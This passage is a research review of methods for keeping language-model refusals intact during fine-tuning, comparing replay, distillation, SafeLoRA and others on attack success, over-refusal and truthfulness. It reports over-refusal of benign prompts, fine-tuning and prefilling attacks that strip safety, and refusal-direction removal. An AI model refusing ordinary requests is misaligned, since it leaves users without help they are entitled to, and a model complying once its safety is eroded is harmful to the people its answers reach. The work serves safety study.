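The results fit that description. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured ASR on 240 HarmBench prompts. For over-refusal they used XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them. The figures are averages over three task orders:

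| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama, replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
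| Mistral, replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |

Plain fine-tuning on harmless tasks made both models comply with harmful requests much more often. The size of the increase depended on the order of the tasks. When the science questions came first, Llama's attack success rate was only 10.4% after that stage, but when they came last, it ended at 47.7% on average. Testing a safety method on a single task could therefore easily miss the worst cases.

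### A cost that task scores don't show

Replay on Mistral cut ASR from 52.1% to 1.0%, and the final code score was 53.2, compared with 54.1 after plain fine-tuning. But the model also refused two thirds of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, up from 13.0%, which a developer who looked only at ASR and task scores would miss. A customer who asks the support assistant how to kill a frozen program might get a refusal, and no test of coding or summarizing would predict it.

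A test of over-refusal can understate an increase if the original model already refuses most of the prompts. This happened on OR-Bench-Hard, where replay seemed to raise Llama's over-refusal by only 5 points. On XSTest, over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test truthfulness, abstention or calibration, so replay could have made those worse too.

When the safety examples contained equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was 11 to 15 points lower, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 1 to 6 points higher. The comparison covered two task orders and used replay and distillation together, so it shows that the mixture of prompts matters but not which mixture is best.

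Distillation had far smaller side effects, but it also preserved the original model's faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Llama still refused three quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, whereas plain fine-tuning cut its refusal rate to 11.1%. Whether distillation is a good choice therefore depends on how good the original model was.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two models only on the safety examples, while Kaplan and colleagues, whose self-distillation protected old facts, compared them on the task data. Despite the methods' similar names, one result gives little reason to expect the other.

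The experiments also cast doubt on a third thing to hold fixed, the model's "refusal direction". Earlier work found that this direction in the model's activations separates harmful from harmless prompts, and that removing it nearly stops refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mention ProCon, which penalizes drift along it. In their own tests, distillation kept Mistral's refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.976, but ASR was 46.7%. After replay, the similarity was only 0.718 and ASR was 1.0%. Plain fine-tuning moved the direction about as far as replay did (0.737) and made the model less safe.

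With Llama, removing each model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after replay. The replay-trained model must have been refusing through some other mechanism, perhaps a different layer or several directions together. Checking that the refusal direction is intact is therefore a poor substitute for testing refusals, and presumably a worse one for testing honesty.

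The comparison is fairly solid. Replay and distillation differed only in the loss, and a control that matched their batches and number of updates changed the results for plain fine-tuning by at most 3.3 points. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave the same pattern. Results from a smaller check on Gemma 2 9B went in the same direction, though that model's initial ASR was so low (2.1%) that the methods had little room to differ.

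### What the other methods hold fixed

Refusal-preserving methods differ in what they constrain and in which prompts they use to do it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six methods from research on continual learning, which studies how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. They first gave a base model safety training on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, then fine-tuned it as if for a customer. These are their results for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on school maths problems:

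| Method | What it preserves | ASR | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Weights that matter for the safety training | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | For each weight, the larger of the changes from the two rounds of training | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| LwF | The last hidden state on the customer's data | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | The loss on stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
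| DER | The raw output scores on stored refusals | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Refresh Learning | Stored refusals, replayed after a brief unlearning step | 0.2% | 22.0% |

EWC did poorly, as it did with old facts. DER is the same kind of distillation that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested. Its 250 stored examples for this task were all harmful requests with refusals.

A-GEM works on the direction of each training step. It compares the gradient for the customer's task, *g*<sub>user</sub>, with the gradient for the stored safety examples, *g*<sub>safe</sub>. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

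$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

With *g*<sub>user</sub> = (3, −1) and *g*<sub>safe</sub> = (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns the task, but the update no longer conflicts with the safety examples. The correction doesn't account for any behaviour that the stored examples don't cover.

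LwF is unusual in needing no stored safety data, because it compares hidden states on the customer's data. When 10% of the customer's examples were harmful, it refused 3.0% of benign prompts after maths training, compared with 14.4% for DER. But when 20% were harmful, its ASR rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. DER's stored refusals seem to have made it more robust but also more likely to refuse.

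Alssum and colleagues compare these over-refusal rates with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning, which probably overstates how much over-refusal the methods add. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that plain fine-tuning sharply lowered over-refusal in their experiments, so part of the gap may be over-refusal that the model already had. The model's over-refusal rate before the customer's fine-tuning would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include it. Alssum and colleagues also write that helpfulness involves truthful answers, but their main experiments test only harmful compliance, over-refusal and task skill.

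Replay needs safety examples, and most developers who start from someone else's model don't have the ones used to train it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model write its own examples. They prompt it to write safety-related requests, collect its answers to them, and filter out repetitive, garbled or off-topic requests. A separate safety model flags unsafe answers for revision. These examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, with equal numbers of revised and unrevised answers where possible.

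Replaying generated safety examples reduced the share of harmful responses from Llama 3 8B from 6.28% to 0.58%, averaged over five tasks. For OLMo 2, the one model in the study whose original safety data are public, the generated examples worked about as well as the originals (0.50% harmful responses with generated examples and 0.60% with the originals). Replaying the public BeaverTails data instead raised Llama's rate to 31.60%, so the quality of the replayed answers matters. With the generated examples, however, Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a pronoun test and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions.

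In one example in *GR-SAP*, Llama agreed to describe a murder scene for someone writing a crime novel. Fang and colleagues present this as a potentially hazardous answer of the kind they revise. Training on many such revisions could also teach a model to refuse novelists, which neither of their evaluation metrics, the share of harmful responses and task accuracy, would measure.

SafeLoRA needs no examples at all. It subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the instruction-tuned model to find what instruction tuning changed. For each weight matrix, this difference *V* gives a projection:

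$$P = \frac{V V^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

where the denominator measures the overall size of *V*. SafeLoRA then multiplies the fine-tuning update by *P*. If the direction changes so much that the cosine similarity with the original update is at or below a threshold, it uses the projected version, and otherwise it leaves the update alone. The idea is to confine risky updates to directions that instruction tuning also used.

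Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to their plainly fine-tuned models. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama's attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's attack success rate didn't fall. Raising the threshold to 1.0 lowered it from 77.5% to 50.4% in one task order, so the choice of threshold evidently matters. The study did not check how the projection affected task scores.

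### Truthfulness beside attack success

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports TruthfulQA scores and attack success rates for the same models. The paper's own method leaves out the training examples that would change the model most, rather than holding anything fixed. In each batch, it discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, then trains on those remaining whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, which make up a fifth of the batch.

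The examples with the largest gradients mostly have very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 201.7 for the examples with the smallest gradients. Chat models tend to write at length, so training on a one-word answer forces a large change even if the content is harmless. If a firm's support transcripts are terse, they might also have large gradients.

They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives ASR on AdvBench followed by the TruthfulQA score, both averaged over the four stages and three seeds:

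| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 / 38.2 | 44.2 / 37.8 | 16.6 / 39.7 |
| Random selection | 31.1 / 38.4 | 31.9 / 38.6 | 11.8 / 40.1 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 / 37.8 | 43.6 / 38.6 | 17.8 / 39.7 |
| Gradient clipping | 31.2 / 38.2 | not reported | not reported |
| EWC | 17.4 / 38.1 | 40.2 / 38.0 | 14.1 / 40.5 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 / 42.9 | 23.3 / 40.0 | 6.8 / 42.3 |
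| Medium gradients | 10.2 / 42.5 | 18.3 / 41.5 | 6.0 / 42.8 |
| Small gradients | 8.4 / 50.2 | 13.3 / 45.5 | 3.0 / 48.6 |

On Qwen2.5, EWC cut ASR from 36.7% to 17.4% and did not change the TruthfulQA score. O-LoRA, which makes each new task's update orthogonal to the earlier ones, reached almost the same ASR with a TruthfulQA score nearly 5 points higher. A developer who compared the two methods by ASR alone would see little difference between them. ASR varied widely between stages, by about 20 points for O-LoRA, so the similar ASRs may be partly due to chance, but the TruthfulQA scores varied by only about 1 point or less.

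Across the whole table, though, the methods with the lowest ASR usually have the highest TruthfulQA scores, and training on small gradients does best on both for every model. This is evidence that protecting refusals doesn't have to reduce truthfulness. Limiting how much the model changes overall can apparently protect both, while protecting selected weights may protect only refusals.

Bach and colleagues recommend medium gradients as the default because small ones lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. They describe the choice as one between safety and task skill. But the same table shows that small gradients also raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.0 to 7.7 points. For most uses of an assistant, that gain seems to far outweigh the loss in task performance, which is a good reason to reject their recommendation.

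The KL penalty barely improved either measure, which is surprising given the success of distillation elsewhere. *Continual Safety Alignment* describes it only as a penalty against the aligned model and doesn't give its strength, so a stronger or differently placed penalty might have worked. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume that adding a penalty on outputs will work.

Bach and colleagues say that their method maintains factual accuracy, but they don't report TruthfulQA scores for the original models. A score of 42.5 could mean that the model lost nothing, or that it lost 10 points where plain fine-tuning lost 14. They also don't state which of TruthfulQA's formats they used. They do report the original ASR for two models, 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for Llama, so changes in safety can be measured for those two.

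Bach and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, although they trained on general instructions first to reduce it. If the low ASR of some methods came with many more refusals of harmless requests, the paper's results wouldn't show it.

### What an average can hide

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) includes truthfulness in its main result, but only as part of an average. The method combines several of the ideas above. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect the model's answers to those examples, typically about eight per layer. During fine-tuning, it removes most of each update's movement along those directions. It restricts movement both ways, whereas A-GEM removes movement only if it would raise the loss on the safety examples. SafeAnchor also penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the 500 examples.

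After each task, SafeAnchor checks the refusal rate on 200 HarmBench prompts and replays safety examples if the rate has dropped by more than 5%. This check would detect a loss of refusals but not of truthfulness.

Guo and colleagues define their safety score as

$$\text{Safety} = \frac{\text{HarmBench} + \text{TruthfulQA} + (100 - \text{BBQ bias})}{3}$$

where HarmBench is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and BBQ is a test of social bias. After training on medicine, law and code, the score for Llama 2 7B fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with plain fine-tuning, but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Guo and colleagues describe this as retaining 93.2% of the model's original safety.

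They don't report the three parts separately. A fall of 6.2 points in the average is a fall of 18.6 points in the total, and it matters a great deal where those points went. The parts below are invented, but they add up to the published averages:

| Invented case | HarmBench | TruthfulQA | 100 − BBQ bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 96.2 | 84.0 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| After, with the loss shared equally | 90.0 | 77.8 | 87.8 | 85.2 |
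| After, with the loss all in truthfulness | 96.2 | 65.4 | 94.0 | 85.2 |

In both cases the model retains 93.2% of its "safety". In the last row, it refuses exactly as often as before but has lost more than a fifth of its TruthfulQA score. Developers need to know about this kind of change, but they can't tell it apart from a mild decline on every measure by looking at the published average.

The original model's TruthfulQA score must have been at least 74.2, because the average is 91.4 and neither of the other two parts can exceed 100. Bach and colleagues report scores between 38 and 50 for newer models. Fine-tuning could explain some of that gap but probably not most of it, so the two studies presumably score the test differently. If Guo and colleagues counted every answer that avoids a falsehood as truthful, refusing more often could raise a model's scores on both HarmBench and TruthfulQA.

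SafeAnchor's results are good evidence that its combination of methods preserves something valuable, but they provide almost no evidence about truthfulness without the three numbers, which would take one more table to report.

### Which behaviours the studies measure

The table below covers the main evaluation in each study:

| Study | ASR or a similar measure | Over-refusal | Truthfulness | Abstention | Calibration |
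|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alssum and colleagues | Yes | For three of the methods | No | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bach and colleagues | Yes | No | After fine-tuning only | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | No | Only within an average | No | No |

None of these studies measures both over-refusal and truthfulness. A method could therefore look good in any of them by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, or by making all its answers less accurate, depending on which measure the study omits.

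Bach and colleagues come closest to measuring abstention, because the reading-comprehension set they used, SQuAD v2, includes questions that the text doesn't answer. They report only an overall score, which was 50.1 for Qwen3 4B after maths training with each of the five methods they list. About half of the questions in the standard test set are unanswerable, so a model would score roughly 50 by abstaining from every question. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether the model did this.

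Measuring calibration would take little extra work. Several of these studies already score multiple-choice questions, and the probabilities the model gives to the options would be enough to calculate ECE and the Brier score before and after fine-tuning.

### How far to trust the safety scores

Even the ASR column is less certain than it looks, because language models produced the labels. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used one model to label responses as harmful and another, WildGuard, to label them as refusals. They point out that no human checked either set of labels, and that the labelling models' error rates on responses from the fine-tuned models are unknown. The model that labelled harm was trained specifically for HarmBench responses, but they also used it on responses to three other sets of prompts.

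The results suggest that the two judges sometimes disagree. WildGuard classified 72% of the original Mistral's responses to 60 toxic OR-Bench prompts as refusals, while the other judge classified 43% of the model's responses to 320 prompts from the same collection as harmful. If a response can't be both a refusal and harmful, the two shares should total no more than 100%, but they total 115%. The prompts weren't the same, and chance could account for part of the excess. Some of the rest probably comes from responses that open with a refusal but then help, which one judge may count as safe and the other as harmful.

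Judging errors of this kind don't explain the large effects, because they couldn't plausibly raise a true attack success rate (ASR) of 5% to a measured 38%. They matter more when comparing methods that all work fairly well. For example, Llama's ASR was 1.2% with replay and 4.9% with distillation, a difference of about nine responses out of 240.

Incoherent output is a more serious problem because fine-tuning can cause it. A judge may label garbled text safe, as SORRY-Bench's rules would, so a method that damages the model can seem to protect it.

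*Unforgotten Safety* reports that EWC lowered ASR after training on code from 46.4% to 8.7%, and also lowered the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Alssum and colleagues attribute the lost coding skill to EWC's difficulty in balancing old and new learning, which may fully explain it. But some of the responses counted as safe could have been bad answers instead of refusals, and nobody can tell how many without reading them.

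Researchers could settle most of these questions by hand-sorting a hundred responses from each fine-tuned model into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and nonsense. This would give an error rate for the judge and show whether the models still refused harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have published their prompts, responses and labels, so other researchers could check the pair's models this way without training anything.

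## Why would protecting refusals leave honesty and calibration unprotected?

The main reason is probably that the protection applies only to safety prompts. Abstention is also harder to protect than refusal, because the right time to say "I don't know" changes as a model learns and forgets. Two other explanations concern what calibration is and where in an answer the errors occur. The evidence for the four is uneven:

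| Explanation | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The protective term depends only on safety prompts, so updates that change only other answers cost nothing | Shown for the loss; inferred for real training |
| Targets | Declining a harmful request stays right whatever the model knows, but "I don't know" becomes false once the model learns the fact | True by definition; inferred as a cause of failure |
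| Calibration | Calibration belongs to many answers together, and matching probabilities on refusals doesn't preserve it | Follows from the definition; untested in refusal-preserving methods |
| Position | The first few tokens largely determine a refusal, while false facts often come later | Shown for refusals; untested for factual errors |

### What a penalty on safety prompts leaves free

The protective terms that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used depend only on the model's outputs for 500 stored safety examples. An update that leaves those outputs unchanged adds nothing to either term, even if it makes the model invent facts, such as which school a botanist attended. This follows from the formula, but it is only an inference that ordinary fine-tuning makes such updates, because a change to shared weights usually affects many answers at once and could alter the safety outputs too.

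The protection didn't fully extend even to other harmful requests. With replay and distillation together, Llama complied with fewer HarmBench prompts than it originally had, but its attack success rate on toxic prompts from OR-Bench was 4.7%, slightly above the original model's 4.1%. Plain fine-tuning gave 28.6% on those prompts, so the protective terms did help. Any protection for questions about botanists would presumably be weaker.

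*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, by Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, provides better evidence. It reports truthfulness before and after fine-tuning with several methods that preserve refusals. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Their own method looks for directions in the model's activations that carry information about refusals but not about hallucination. It then removes the part of each training step that lies along those directions.

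The table gives ASR on AdvBench and the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gave the true option the highest probability:

| Method | Llama, ASR | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, ASR | Qwen, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.8% | 34.8% | 0.2% | 47.3% |
| Standard SFT | 9.2% | 34.6% | 0.2% | 47.5% |
| LoRA | 2.9% | 33.2% | 0.6% | 43.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 3.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% | 43.5% |
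| SaLoRA (freezes a safety module) | 1.4% | 34.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
| SAP (safety-aware probing) | 14.0% | 27.5% | 0.6% | 41.0% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' method | 0.6% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 49.3% |

With SAP, Qwen complied with about two more harmful prompts out of roughly 500 than before, while its TruthfulQA score fell by 6.3 points. The coverage explanation predicts this pattern, but LoRA without any protection kept Qwen's refusals just as well, so SAP had little refusal loss to prevent. Mahmoud and colleagues' method also protects only refusals, yet truthfulness didn't fall on either model. Truthfulness can therefore decline when a method doesn't cover it, but something else has to cause the decline.

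The rival methods' scores may also be too low. SaLoRA reduced Qwen's accuracy on the training task from 75% to 21%, about what guessing would give, which suggests that its default settings didn't suit the model. TruthfulQA is small enough that differences of 2 or 3 points in the table could be due to chance.

### Stored admissions of ignorance go out of date

Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is right no matter how much chemistry the model learns during fine-tuning, so developers can write the refusal once and replay it during training indefinitely. But an answer like "I don't know where that botanist studied" becomes wrong once the model learns where the botanist studied.

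Suppose a developer stores 200 questions the model can't answer, each paired with "I don't know", and replays them during fine-tuning. If the model learns the answers to 60 of them from the fine-tuning data, 30% of the stored responses are false by the end of training, and replaying those trains the model to deny knowledge it has. Forgetting causes the opposite problem, because nothing trains the model to say "I don't know" about a lost fact that isn't among the stored questions.

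Tests can go out of date in the same way. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions into known and unknown by whether the model answered them correctly before training. It then measures whether the trained model stays accurate on the known questions and abstains on the unknown ones. This makes sense when training teaches only abstention. If training also teaches facts, the model should now answer some of the questions marked as unknown.

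Kang and colleagues ran a control with randomly placed "I don't know" labels, and its results suggest that it matters whether the labels match what the model knows. No experiment has shown, however, that outdated labels make a model abstain indiscriminately during replay. The effect may be small for the support-transcript assistant, because transcripts about a firm's products will rarely teach it about botanists.

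A more important and general reason may be that refusing and abstaining depend on different information. The wording of a harmful request usually shows why the model should decline it, so a few hundred examples can teach a rule that applies to new requests. But a question about an obscure botanist looks like one about a famous botanist, so to abstain correctly the model has to use its internal signal of whether it recognizes the subject. A fixed set of examples may teach it to rely on the wording or format instead.

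Meanwhile, the task data usually discourage abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for accuracy on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, almost completely suppressed abstention, whether through SFT or ordinary reinforcement learning. Without this training, the model abstained more often as the researchers sampled more answers and took the majority, so it evidently had some tendency to abstain.

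Developers could keep stored labels current by retesting the model during training and updating the labels. Gekhman and colleagues used 170 answers per question, so each check of 500 questions at that rate would require 85,000 short answers. A smaller sample would probably be enough.

### Matching old probabilities is not the same as staying calibrated

Calibration depends on accuracy over many answers, so a loss term that protects it needs questions with right or wrong answers, which refusal text doesn't supply. Distillation on "I can't help with that" preserves the probability of each word in that refusal, but it provides no information about how often the model is right when it gives a date with 80% confidence.

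Distillation on factual questions would preserve calibration better than protecting refusals alone. If it preserved every output probability on a representative set of questions, the model would give the same answers with the same confidence, so its calibration on those questions wouldn't change. But it would also preserve the overconfidence that instruction-tuned models often already have.

The penalty also conflicts with learning. Suppose the frozen teacher gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, and the student trains on that answer with a distillation penalty of weight λ. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the total loss is lowest when the student's probability is

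$$p^{*} = \frac{1 + \lambda p_0}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 1 and a teacher that gives the right answer a probability of 10%, the student settles at 55%. Under greedy decoding, it will then give the right answer every time, but with only 55% confidence. Over many such questions, its accuracy would be 100% and its ECE 0.45. Even well-placed distillation can therefore preserve accuracy without preserving calibration, though the size of this effect in practice is uncertain because real answers have more than two options and training rarely reaches the exact minimum.

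### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B.

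When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama continued it 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and it changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens.

Their protective loss therefore restricts early tokens most. If training has already multiplied a training token's probability by *r*, the loss scales the next push on that token by

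$$w = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" uses a fine-tuning loss in which a larger β keeps a token's probability closer to the original model's. It sets β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has raised a token's probability tenfold, the push to raise it further is 48% as strong as in ordinary fine-tuning for the first token, 2% for tokens two to five and 89% for later ones. If the training answer is "He studied at the University of Leipzig", the one word that could be a fabrication, "Leipzig", comes at about the seventh token, where the loss hardly restrains it.

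Restricting the loss was enough to protect refusals. After training on summaries of conversations, Llama's attack success rate was 23.4% with standard supervised fine-tuning and 3.2% with the restricted loss, and summary quality was almost the same. The restriction affected school maths more, lowering accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Qi and colleagues compared only harmfulness and task performance, so it isn't known whether the models made more false statements.

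The position explanation fits long answers much better than short ones. In the EntityQuestions experiments, the false fact is often the first word. Abstentions also tend to open with a set phrase such as "I don't know", so a limit on early tokens might protect them fairly well, provided the original model would have abstained on the training questions. Researchers would need to mark the first false word in each answer to find out how much position matters.

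Refusals also don't have to depend so heavily on the opening. Qi and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary instructions. This reduced the attack success rate with five harmful tokens supplied from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages also extended the effect further into the response. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 over tokens 20 to 100, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. As safety training improves in this way, the contrast between refusals and factual errors should shrink.

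### An example of partial overlap

The coverage explanation is strictly true only if refusal and honesty share nothing inside the model. If they share a component, protecting one should partly affect the other. An invented example shows how much. Let *a* be the model's tendency to decline and *b* a separate tendency to admit ignorance, with

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.3a+b)}}$$

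The model starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.4. Fine-tuning lowers each by 2 unless something prevents it.

| | *a* | *b* | Refuses a harmful request | Abstains on an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| After plain fine-tuning | 0 | −1.6 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With *a* held at 2 | 2 | −1.6 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| With *a* raised to 5 | 5 | −1.6 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

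Holding *a* fixed preserves refusals completely, but it prevents only 10 points of the 56-point drop in abstention that plain fine-tuning causes. The model abstains about a third as often as before, and a refusal test would not detect this change.

Supervised replay can make a model refuse more than it originally did, as in the last row. This recovers more of the lost abstention. But to bring abstention back to 0.73, *a* would have to reach about 8.7, and a model with such a strong tendency to decline would probably refuse many harmless requests too.

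### Does overlap protect honesty or work against it?

Protecting refusals could protect or weaken another behaviour, depending on whether the component they share makes that behaviour more or less likely. The limited evidence suggests that it protects abstention. Son and colleagues found an overlap between harmful and unanswerable prompts, which supports a positive weight like the 0.3 in the example but doesn't establish its size.

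For truthfulness, Mahmoud and colleagues found a conflict. They trained a very small LoRA update on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a single "hallucination direction" in Llama 3 8B's activations. They then pushed the activations the opposite way with increasing strength:

| Strength of the push | TruthfulQA accuracy | ASR on AdvBench | ASR on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
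| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Making the model more truthful severely weakened its refusals. Two existing methods for raising truthfulness, ITI and TruthX, also made it comply with more harmful requests.

To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues examined attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers fell. If the log-probability of the wrong answer fell further, they counted the head as supporting hallucination. They looked for refusal heads the same way, by comparing refusals with harmful answers. Many heads appeared in both groups, and disabling the 20 heads with the most overlap greatly increased the attack success rate.

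The trade-off looks real, but the explanation for it is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues found the refusal heads using 157 harmful prompts on which steering had already broken the model's refusals, which makes an overlap with the steering effect more likely. The published results also don't include steering with equal strength in a random direction or removing 20 random heads. Those comparisons would be useful because strong interference of any kind might damage refusals.

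In the example, their account gives truthful answering a negative weight on *a*. Suppose the logit of a correct answer (the number that the formula turns into a probability) is 1 − 0.3*a*. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.60 when *a* = 2, and it rises to 0.73 if fine-tuning lowers *a* to 0. Protecting refusals would then prevent a gain in accuracy rather than a loss.

The two findings are compatible, because a stronger general tendency to decline would make a model abstain more and attempt fewer answers, and it can only answer correctly when it attempts an answer. The effect on a "truthfulness" score depends on whether abstentions earn credit, as they do in TruthfulQA's original scoring, or only correct answers count.

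There may not be a separate part of the weights for safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and identified the directions in which the two differed most. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful fine-tuning than for useful fine-tuning.

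The weight directions linked to safety training also affect maths skill. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along those directions. Maths training then improved maths more, and harmful training increased harm more, than when they kept the part along random directions. When they removed the safety-linked directions from an update trained on 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, maths skill and harmfulness fell together. Among the updates they compared, the strongest overlap was often between maths and harmful training, not between harmful and safety training.

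An earlier version of the paper had the broader title *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*. The added "Linearly" matters because the experiments don't rule out a more complicated separation. They also don't rule out a very narrow one, such as a single refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 chat models and could remove it with little effect on other abilities. The smallest set Ponkshe and colleagues tested held 1% of the directions in each weight matrix, or about 40 in Llama 2 7B, and one important direction could go unnoticed among them.

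Ponkshe and colleagues measured maths performance and harmfulness, not honesty. But their results suggest that methods such as SafeLoRA, which constrain directions in the weights, restrict general learning as well as unsafe learning. Such methods might therefore prevent some loss of truthfulness, although SafeLoRA's scores in the first comparison don't show this. The findings are less relevant to replay, which doesn't confine updates to chosen directions.

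### Coverage can't be the whole explanation

Missing coverage isn't the only problem, because several methods aimed directly at honesty or at facts also fail. EWC protected old facts poorly, and rehearsal of "I don't know" examples nearly removed the HotpotQA model's abstention difference. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues report that rehearsal also reduced the MedMCQA model's mean difference, from 34.6 to 8.1 points.

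In-context learning, which puts worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights, lowered the HotpotQA model's mean abstention difference from 31.1 to 14.3 points. A method that explicitly addresses honesty can therefore still make it worse.

A method doesn't always need examples of a behaviour to protect it. Kaplan and colleagues adapted their self-distillation loss from learning without forgetting (LwF), Li and Hoiem's 2016 continual-learning method. The adapted loss preserved facts that never appeared in training. In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, LwF also protected refusals well during maths training without any stored safety examples. The two versions differ in what they match, and neither study measured both facts and refusals. Together, though, they suggest that a penalty on the task data could protect several behaviours at once. Bach and colleagues' results also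 suggest that one method can protect several behaviours, since training only on examples with small gradients gave the best refusal and TruthfulQA scores without any protective term.

A method that preserves refusals need not protect honesty, most plausibly because its data doesn't cover honesty. Adding honesty examples may not be enough, probably because the result also depends on the target responses and the form of the penalty. Rehearsal seems to have taught the model to abstain indiscriminately, while EWC used suitable data but the wrong kind of penalty.

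### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have added refusal replay to fine-tuning and then measured abstention and calibration. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study comes closest. An experiment on honesty could reuse their design with different data and more tests. It could also keep their control, in which the stored examples stayed in the batches but had no weight in the loss.

It should start with a chat model that already abstains much more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, since otherwise there would be little to lose. The task data should include both familiar and unfamiliar facts, sorted with SLiCK. Researchers would then train copies of the model under these conditions:

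| Added to the task data | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| 500 stored refusals, with no weight in the loss | How much honesty plain fine-tuning removes |
| 500 refusals, replayed | Whether protecting refusals also protects abstention |
| 500 refusals, with distillation | Whether matching probabilities on refusals affects calibration |
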